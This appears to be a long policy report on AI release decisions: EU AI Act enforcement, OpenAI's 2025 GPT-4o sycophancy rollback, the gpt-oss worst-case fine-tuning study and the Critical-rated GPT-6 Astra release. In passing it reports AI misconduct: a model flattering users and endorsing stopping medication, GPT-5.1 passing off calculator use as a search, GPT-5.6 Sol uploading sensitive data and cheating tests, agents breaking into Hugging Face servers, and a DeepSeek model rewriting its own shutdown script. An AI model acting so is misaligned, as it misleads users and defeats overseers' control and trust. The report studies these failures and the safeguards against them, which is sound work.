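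The AI Office may struggle to check many such defences. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs had called for an AI safety unit of 100. A panel of 60 independent scientists also supports the office (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

The work is harder because developers can choose their own methods. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that the office has to enforce the law using definitions that the companies partly write themselves. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make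 companies' choices visible, such as what they count as "safe" and when they stop testing, without dictating those choices. The exception depends on several such choices, including which benchmarks are relevant and how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material".

No developer is publicly known to have used the exception. METR (2025) included a section on similarly safe models in its template for frameworks under the code, and OpenAI has described how its practices fit the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The lack of public examples is weak evidence that nobody uses the exception, because a developer that uses it need not publish a summary of its Model Report, and the AI Office might be the only outside body that knows.

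### Harmonised standards

The code is meant to be temporary, and under the AI Act developers can rely on it until a European harmonised standard covers the same duties. A harmonised standard is a codified standard that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers, whereas the code as a whole gives no such presumption.

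Progress towards a standard for the most advanced models has been slow. In February 2026, Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, was still urging the AI Office and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to standardise evaluations, documentation and incident reports. Much of CEN and CENELEC's work under the Act concerns a different category, "high-risk" systems such as software for screening job applicants. The EU has postponed the rules for most of these systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028.

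Even a narrow harmonised standard on evaluation could make the exception easier to enforce. It could specify which benchmarks to use for each risk, how hard evaluators should try to draw out the model's capabilities, and what margin of error counts as negligible. The AI Office could then check a developer's comparison without first arguing about the method, although the developer would still have to determine whether a new tool had created a danger that none of the benchmarks measured.

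## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a routine change that passed its checks

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's tests and in a trial with real users. By 27 April OpenAI could see that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tended to please people at the expense of honest advice. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

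ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation OpenAI published that week. The software developer Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" and much preferred OpenAI's second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the release process in unusual detail.

Some of the flattery was merely silly, as when the model told a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business idea. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recalls a more worrying case, in which a person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI itself said that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

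### How user approval entered the training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it trained the model further on examples of ideal responses and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affected how the model behaved after training.

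The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how such a shift can happen:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the other signals | 0.8 | 0.6 |
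| Score from user feedback | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if user feedback counts for 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Total if user feedback counts for 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

In this example, the flattering answer scores higher once user feedback makes up more than about 29% of the total. Below that, the new signal looks harmless and is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The update also included changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. Each of these changes had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have contributed to the failure. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, so the failure cannot be attributed to testing the changes only separately.

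### What each check measured

OpenAI's release process had four kinds of check. The table adds some details from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts) | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | No test tracked sycophancy |
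| Spot checks by expert testers, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Some testers thought it felt slightly off | No score, and no power to block the launch |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | The versions that went on to the user trial were among the best scorers | Harm to a well-meaning user from too much agreement |
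| A/B test (a trial that gives a few users the new version) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily | Whether the answers they liked were good for them |

Only the safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results mainly to track its overall progress. Its separate process for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, applied to models that might be at the frontier and would not have detected flattery anyway.

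The A/B test was the weakest of the four pieces of evidence, although it seems to have been the deciding factor. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would do well on that test because it flattered them. The good result therefore added very little to what OpenAI already knew from training.

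### The testers' warning

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said this version felt off because it was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

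Both accounts could be true if nobody raised the Slack discussion in the formal review. But managers can dismiss a vague unease about style much more easily than a named fault, and OpenAI had already prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section against it. People noticed the breach, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

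OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update, despite good evaluations and trial results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch, and later called this the wrong decision. This framing treated release as the default and left the doubters to prove their case. Under a safety case, the developer must instead show that the update is safe to release.

Under the offshore industry's rule for conflicting results, OpenAI would have had to find out why the testers' judgments differed from the numbers. The reason would not have been hard to find, because people often like being flattered, and the testers had noticed flattery that users were rewarding.

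### Why the update looked ordinary

OpenAI expected "a fairly subtle update" and did not announce it in advance. That was reasonable from an engineer's point of view, since the company had released several similar updates and had not built a new kind of product. But it had changed the model's training objective, and it was about to release the model to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom were asking for deeply personal advice. Applying European rail law's criteria of novelty and failure consequence would at least have drawn attention to both facts.

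The best argument for treating the update lightly was that it could be reversed. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The full rollback took about 24 hours, which is much faster than restoring the old controls at a level crossing. But the rollback could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

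Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March that was also among those OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At that time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

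This complicates any rule that approves an update if it is no worse than its predecessor. The predecessor may appear safe only because nobody looked for the relevant harm. A test comparing the April version with the March one might have shown a modest increase in flattery, and someone would still have had to decide how much was too much.

### Would one more test have been enough?

There is a good case that OpenAI's checklist was simply missing a test for sycophancy. Researchers had described the danger of sycophantic models by 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI mainly concluded that it urgently needed such tests, which it was already working on. On this reading, sycophancy was a known hazard with a known test, so a codified standard was the right tool. Writing a separate risk argument for every update would delay them all,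 including those that fix problems.

OpenAI soon showed that it could measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reports a test on fixed conversations that resemble real ones and could draw out a sycophantic response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% rarer with the GPT-5 model among free users and 75% rarer among paying users.

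An average score can still hide high rates of sycophancy on particular topics. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude would have passed a test that only required the average to be below 10%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but if the launch test uses a similar score, the test becomes a less independent check, for much the same reason as the thumbs-up data.

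Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, agrees that OpenAI should have had the tests, but says this is only part of the story and asks what they would have shown. The larger difficulty is that a developer can only run tests that someone has thought of. A sycophancy test would have addressed the April 2025 fault, but not the next fault that nobody had listed. Such a fault later appeared in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

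A short risk argument, not necessarily a full safety case, could have helped with that. Someone would have had to write down what had changed, what harm the change could plausibly cause, and which check would reveal that harm. Because the update newly rewarded user approval, flattery would have been one of the first harms to come to mind, and anyone looking for a check that would reveal it would have found that the test was missing. The burden would be small if OpenAI required this only when it changes a reward signal or when its testers object.

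A page of reasoning might not have stopped the launch. The Model Behavior team had apparently already identified the fault, and the people making the decision gave more weight to the quantitative results. OpenAI needed a rule blocking any release with an unresolved warning, whether the release was justified by codified standards or by its own risk argument.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised such a rule in its second account. It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of rough measurements or qualitative signals and even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

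- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give more weight to spot checks;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first account the company had also undertaken to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate feedback.

One of OpenAI's lessons from the update was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". This is a fair warning against complacency, but it cannot be a rule for sorting releases, because a company that updates its models every few weeks has to treat some changes as smaller than others.

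### Behaviour tests since then

OpenAI's testing has grown since then. It created new sets of tests alongside an update to GPT-5 that went live on 3 October 2025, but didn't publish the results until 27 October. By the following summer, routine updates had their own system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, using simulated users who hold adversarial conversations over many turns. It gives no separate score for sycophancy.

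Those tests found a statistically significant decline on self-harm compared with the previous model. OpenAI had seen no increase in undesirable responses in its online trial, so it launched the update and said it would investigate the discrepancy afterwards. This uncomfortably resembles April 2025, when favourable results from users also outweighed a warning. But this time the trial measured harmful responses directly, which is much better evidence than popularity, and the offline test was deliberately full of hard cases. A small trial could still miss rare failures, which may be fatal when they involve self-harm.

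Nearly three months later, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, partly to reduce flattery. Infobae reports that the 29 October version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a mental-health benchmark fell from 51.73 to 48.68. OpenAI published no comparison showing that flattery had decreased. Hallucination is on the list of behaviours that can block a launch, so the company presumably judged this increase acceptable, but outsiders cannot tell how large an increase it would have rejected.

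If OpenAI did block a launch over a model's behaviour, it would probably not publish a system card, so the published record is biased towards cases where a model was released despite a warning. Even so, the record shows that a bad test result does not automatically block a release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its testing indicated that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks the model would do something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. This rate was well above GPT-5.5's. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI acknowledged the increase and described the absolute number as low.

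That figure came from the most promising approach so far to the missing-test problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary evaluations require "knowing what harms to measure". OpenAI instead takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. An automated auditor then searches the new answers for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds.

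*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 types of misbehaviour. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases where a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 54% of cases, barely better than chance. The audit would also have found the calculator trick before GPT-5.1 came out.

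The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and they underestimated the rate of the calculator trick by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also simulates only one answer at a time, whereas some harm builds up over a long conversation.

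This method would have suited the April 2025 fault fairly well, because the fault was common enough for users to notice at once, but the auditor would still have had to recognise an agreeable answer as misbehaviour. The blogger Zvi wrote in *GPT 5.5*, a review of the card for an April 2026 model, that he was "very not confident" that OpenAI's tests would pick up a new alignment problem.

Independent research supports OpenAI's claim of progress on the original fault. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a study from the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and work by the non-profit Transluce that found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs. GPT-4o stayed available until February 2026, when it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model, according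 to Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*. OpenAI had meant to retire it in August 2025 but kept it for paying customers because so many users objected.

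## OpenAI's gpt-oss: the argument for a release that cannot be recalled

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. It cannot recall them, whereas it had rolled back its GPT-4o update in about a day some three months earlier. gpt-oss was the company's first open language model since GPT-2, according to Interconnects' *gpt-oss*. The larger of its two versions, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single 80 GB data-centre chip, and the smaller runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory.

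Under European rail law, an irreversible change may need a full risk assessment. The gpt-oss release was irreversible, which also limited what OpenAI could use as evidence, because it could not count on most of its usual safeguards.

### What a developer gives up

Most safeguards work because the model runs on the developer's own computers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that after releasing a closed model, the developer can still update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. A developer cannot do any of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. Users can also fine-tune their copy, training it further on their own examples until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could do this.

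A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it. The developer of a closed model can release its weights later but can't recall them afterward, which is a reason to wait when in doubt. Waiting also has drawbacks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation. The leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it.

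The safety case for Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical chatbot was valid for only a year, but a developer can't stop people from using downloaded weights after a set date. The risk argument for releasing weights therefore has to hold for as long as people might use the model and cover the versions they might make from it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that survives publication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved several biology datasets. But the effect was hard to see, since the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data was not halved in this way, so the filtering added little to the case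 for release.

### The worst-case study

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that a serious attacker would modify the model first, so they modified gpt-oss themselves before its release.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. It used its training system to make versions of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused. It trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and released neither. It left out AI self-improvement, the third area in its safety framework, because the model was far from the High threshold there.

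The biology results were mixed:

| Test | Experts' score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (strong individual), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median) | Below |
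| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (strong individual) | Below |

Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of their own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open model.

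The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but would probably be noticed doing so on a live system.

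### The argument and its weak point

OpenAI's case for release comes down to this:

1. Even after a capable attacker has altered it, gpt-oss stays below High in biology and cybersecurity.
2. It adds little to what existing open models already allow.
3. Therefore the release is acceptable.

The first premise concerns absolute risk and the second concerns marginal risk. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the benefits are worth the risk that remains. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may add a small amount of biological capability, and they leave the final judgement to OpenAI's wider process. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and accepted the first premise.

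OpenAI's argument depends mostly on the premise that the altered model did not reach High. Its framework requires sufficient safeguards at that level, and an attacker can remove nearly all safeguards from published weights. If the altered model had reached High, OpenAI could not have met the requirement by pointing out that DeepSeek's model was almost as good.

The first premise looks secure for cybersecurity but much less so for biology, where the altered model beat the experts on some tests and fell short mainly at troubleshooting laboratory work. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, pointed out that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology. The premise could therefore be overturned by a training method that lifted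 the troubleshooting scores above the experts', or by evidence that novices can do serious harm with a model that fails those tests. The tests could also overstate the danger, because most of them are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

A clear lead over other open models would overturn the second premise, and for a while gpt-oss may have had one. OpenAI first compared it mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better. After two more Chinese models came out, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen during the assessment because competitors had released new models. The comparison probably exaggerated any lead, since OpenAI had fine-tuned its own model but not the rivals, and this supports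 OpenAI's conclusion.

### What the reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method rather than repeat its experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat them. The reviewers saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from applying the same method to o4-mini, and had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers.

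They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. It added training data on debugging lab procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, replaced an outdated virology test, and separated refusals from real failures in its results. It declined to let the model choose the best of several attempts on every test, because it expected little gain. Another proposal was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this proposal. Without ProtocolQA, the first premise would have depended heavily on a test that OpenAI had only just built.

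The most serious gap was the lack of public criteria for the High threshold. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it judged the evidence as a whole. Later it said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how capable the altered model was, but they cannot check that it was below High.

METR's task was also narrow. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account and had one reference to a confidential draft removed, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

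### Better methods later

Wallace and colleagues thought they might have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small, the model had only basic tools, and they did not try retraining it on the biology data that had been filtered out. Somebody may improve on all three in a few years, using the same weights. METR mentions another route that it was not asked to consider, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result. People without the skills assumed of the attacker could then download it.

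One reply is that OpenAI was already using better methods than most attackers had. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, so OpenAI's estimate probably already included the easiest gains. Another reply is that better methods also work on newer open models, so an attacker in late 2026 would have little reason to start from gpt-oss. That is probably true, but it is reassuring only because other developers have since published stronger models.

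### The ratchet

Suppose every developer considers it acceptable to release a model that scores at most 3 points above the best open model on some test of dangerous ability. If the best open model now scores 40, the best could score 70 after ten releases, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little.

Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thezvi says that combining an absolute and a relative limit, as OpenAI did, is the right rule for a company set on publishing weights, if a different result would really have stopped the release. He adds that the rule still lets a careful developer accept more risk as irresponsible developers do, and that much depends on what counts as "substantially" worse.

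OpenAI's absolute limit can stop the ratchet only for OpenAI. Once another company publishes a model above High, a second model at that level will seem to add almost nothing. It may add more than test results show. Wallace and colleagues compared only those results, and they admit that how easy a model is to run or fine-tune could also matter. Many more people can run a model that fits on one chip than an equally capable one that needs a server room. Developers could at least make the accumulated increase visible by also comparing each release with the open models available on a fixed date, much as rail companies must add up their earlier changes.

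Supporters of open weights think the danger has been exaggerated. Interconnects argues that the marginal risks have turned out smaller than many people feared, at least for text-only models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that open developers face opaque risk thresholds and norms based mainly on closed models, and calls for confident evidence before any restriction. The criticism of opacity fits the gpt-oss case well, but the demand for confident evidence is harder to accept when a developer can do nothing with evidence that arrives after release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

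### Whether other developers have followed

Experts increasingly recommend OpenAI's method. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning a "necessary step" for open-weight release. Few developers seem to have taken this step. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open weights and reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

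Chinese companies publish especially few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The companies may test more than they publish. DIGITIMES relays a report that DeepSeek quietly completed an evaluation of severe risks, and Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold the details of their internal tests.

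The most important open release of 2026 was probably Kimi K3, which Moonshot published on 16 July. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and that within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard. Moonshot does not appear to have published anything like OpenAI's study. Few attackers could afford to retrain a model of that size, which offers some protection. But any developer can now cite Kimi K3 when arguing that its own release adds little risk.

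Other Chinese developers have taken different precautions. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to more users, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. How much this reduction protects anyone depends on how easily an attacker could train the ability back in, which a worst-case study would measure.

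DeepSeek's December policy comes closer to OpenAI's method. Before publishing weights, the company will retest a model in all four risk areas without the filters that surround its hosted service. ChinaTechNews reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those filters and 12% of the time with them. But switching off outside filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place and adds no new skills, so this test alone would miss much of what Wallace and colleagues were looking for. DeepSeek also does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analyses for its most capable models.

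Worst-case fine-tuning is therefore recommended but not yet good practice, because too few competent developers visibly use it. Cost is one obstacle, since even OpenAI's outside reviewers could not easily have repeated the work. Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend only simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier, which would spare most developers the full expense.

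## OpenAI's Astra: releasing the first model rated Critical

OpenAI published gpt-oss after judging that even an altered version stayed below its High threshold. It could not make that argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, because it rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The argument for releasing Astra therefore had to rest on safeguards, and the framework did not yet specify what safeguards a Critical model needs.

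### What OpenAI had fixed in advance

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is concerned only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of such harm by a known route, and Critical if it could open a route without precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it fits either of two descriptions, here in paraphrase:

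- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

A system is "hardened" if someone has configured it to resist attack.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and puts the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can act without the group, though the board can reverse it.

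| Question | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Which releases need review? | Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release | Whether an update or a new feature changes enough to need one |
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | The description of the threshold | Whether the evidence as a whole fits it |
| What does a High model need? | A list of security practices | How effective the other safeguards must be |
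| What does a Critical model need? | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | What that standard contains |
| May the release go ahead? | Who decides | Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

OpenAI did not expect to need the fourth row so soon. In April 2025, it had no models rated Critical and planned to update the framework before it had one.

The framework also covers smaller releases. OpenAI reviews a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risks. OpenAI expected most deployments to reuse earlier safeguards and need little new testing.

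### Four weeks from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards under similar uncertainty, and the precautionary principle in British safety regulation similarly calls for precautions when a risk is uncertain.

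OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also described new rules under which monitors page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

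That is a codified standard, and OpenAI wrote it within weeks of discovering the need for it. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and many projects stopped until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

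OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted cybersecurity users. Paying customers and developers would get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

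Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating and that the continuing work met its new controls. But the company published only descriptions of individual measures, not a standard for Critical models, so outsiders cannot tell when the condition for resuming was met.

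OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together. Astra's system card still uses the 2025 definition of Critical cyber ability, so OpenAI seems to have released the model before making that revision. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a revised framework since.

### Did Astra meet the threshold?

OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, High because it could find flaws and parts of attacks but could not attack hardened targets unaided from start to finish. Astra was clearly stronger. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript.

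OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) questions this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered two unreported flaws.

The most direct evidence came from tests against real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools. They could supervise the model but not offer it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they had Astra adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating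 system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

This falls somewhat short of a literal reading of the first description, because a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

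OpenAI rated the model Critical anyway. It could probably have cited Irregular's results to defend a lower rating, which would have saved it a lot of work. European railway companies face a similar choice and classify nearly every change as non-significant.

Later evidence supports the rating. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from tests in which models attacked its hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attacks before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

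This test is mainly relevant to the second description, because it examined whether AI can mount new kinds of attack on a hardened company network. A real network might be harder to attack, because AISI's earlier simulated networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms, and this one may have lacked them too. The test also did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop someone from using the models for such attacks.

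### The argument for release

The system card contains a public summary of the Safeguards Report. OpenAI withheld some details from it, including information that might help attackers. The argument can be reconstructed as follows:

| Step | Main support | Did a written requirement settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. | Tests and expert assessments | Partly: OpenAI had defined the level, but the card gives no pass marks for the cyber tests |
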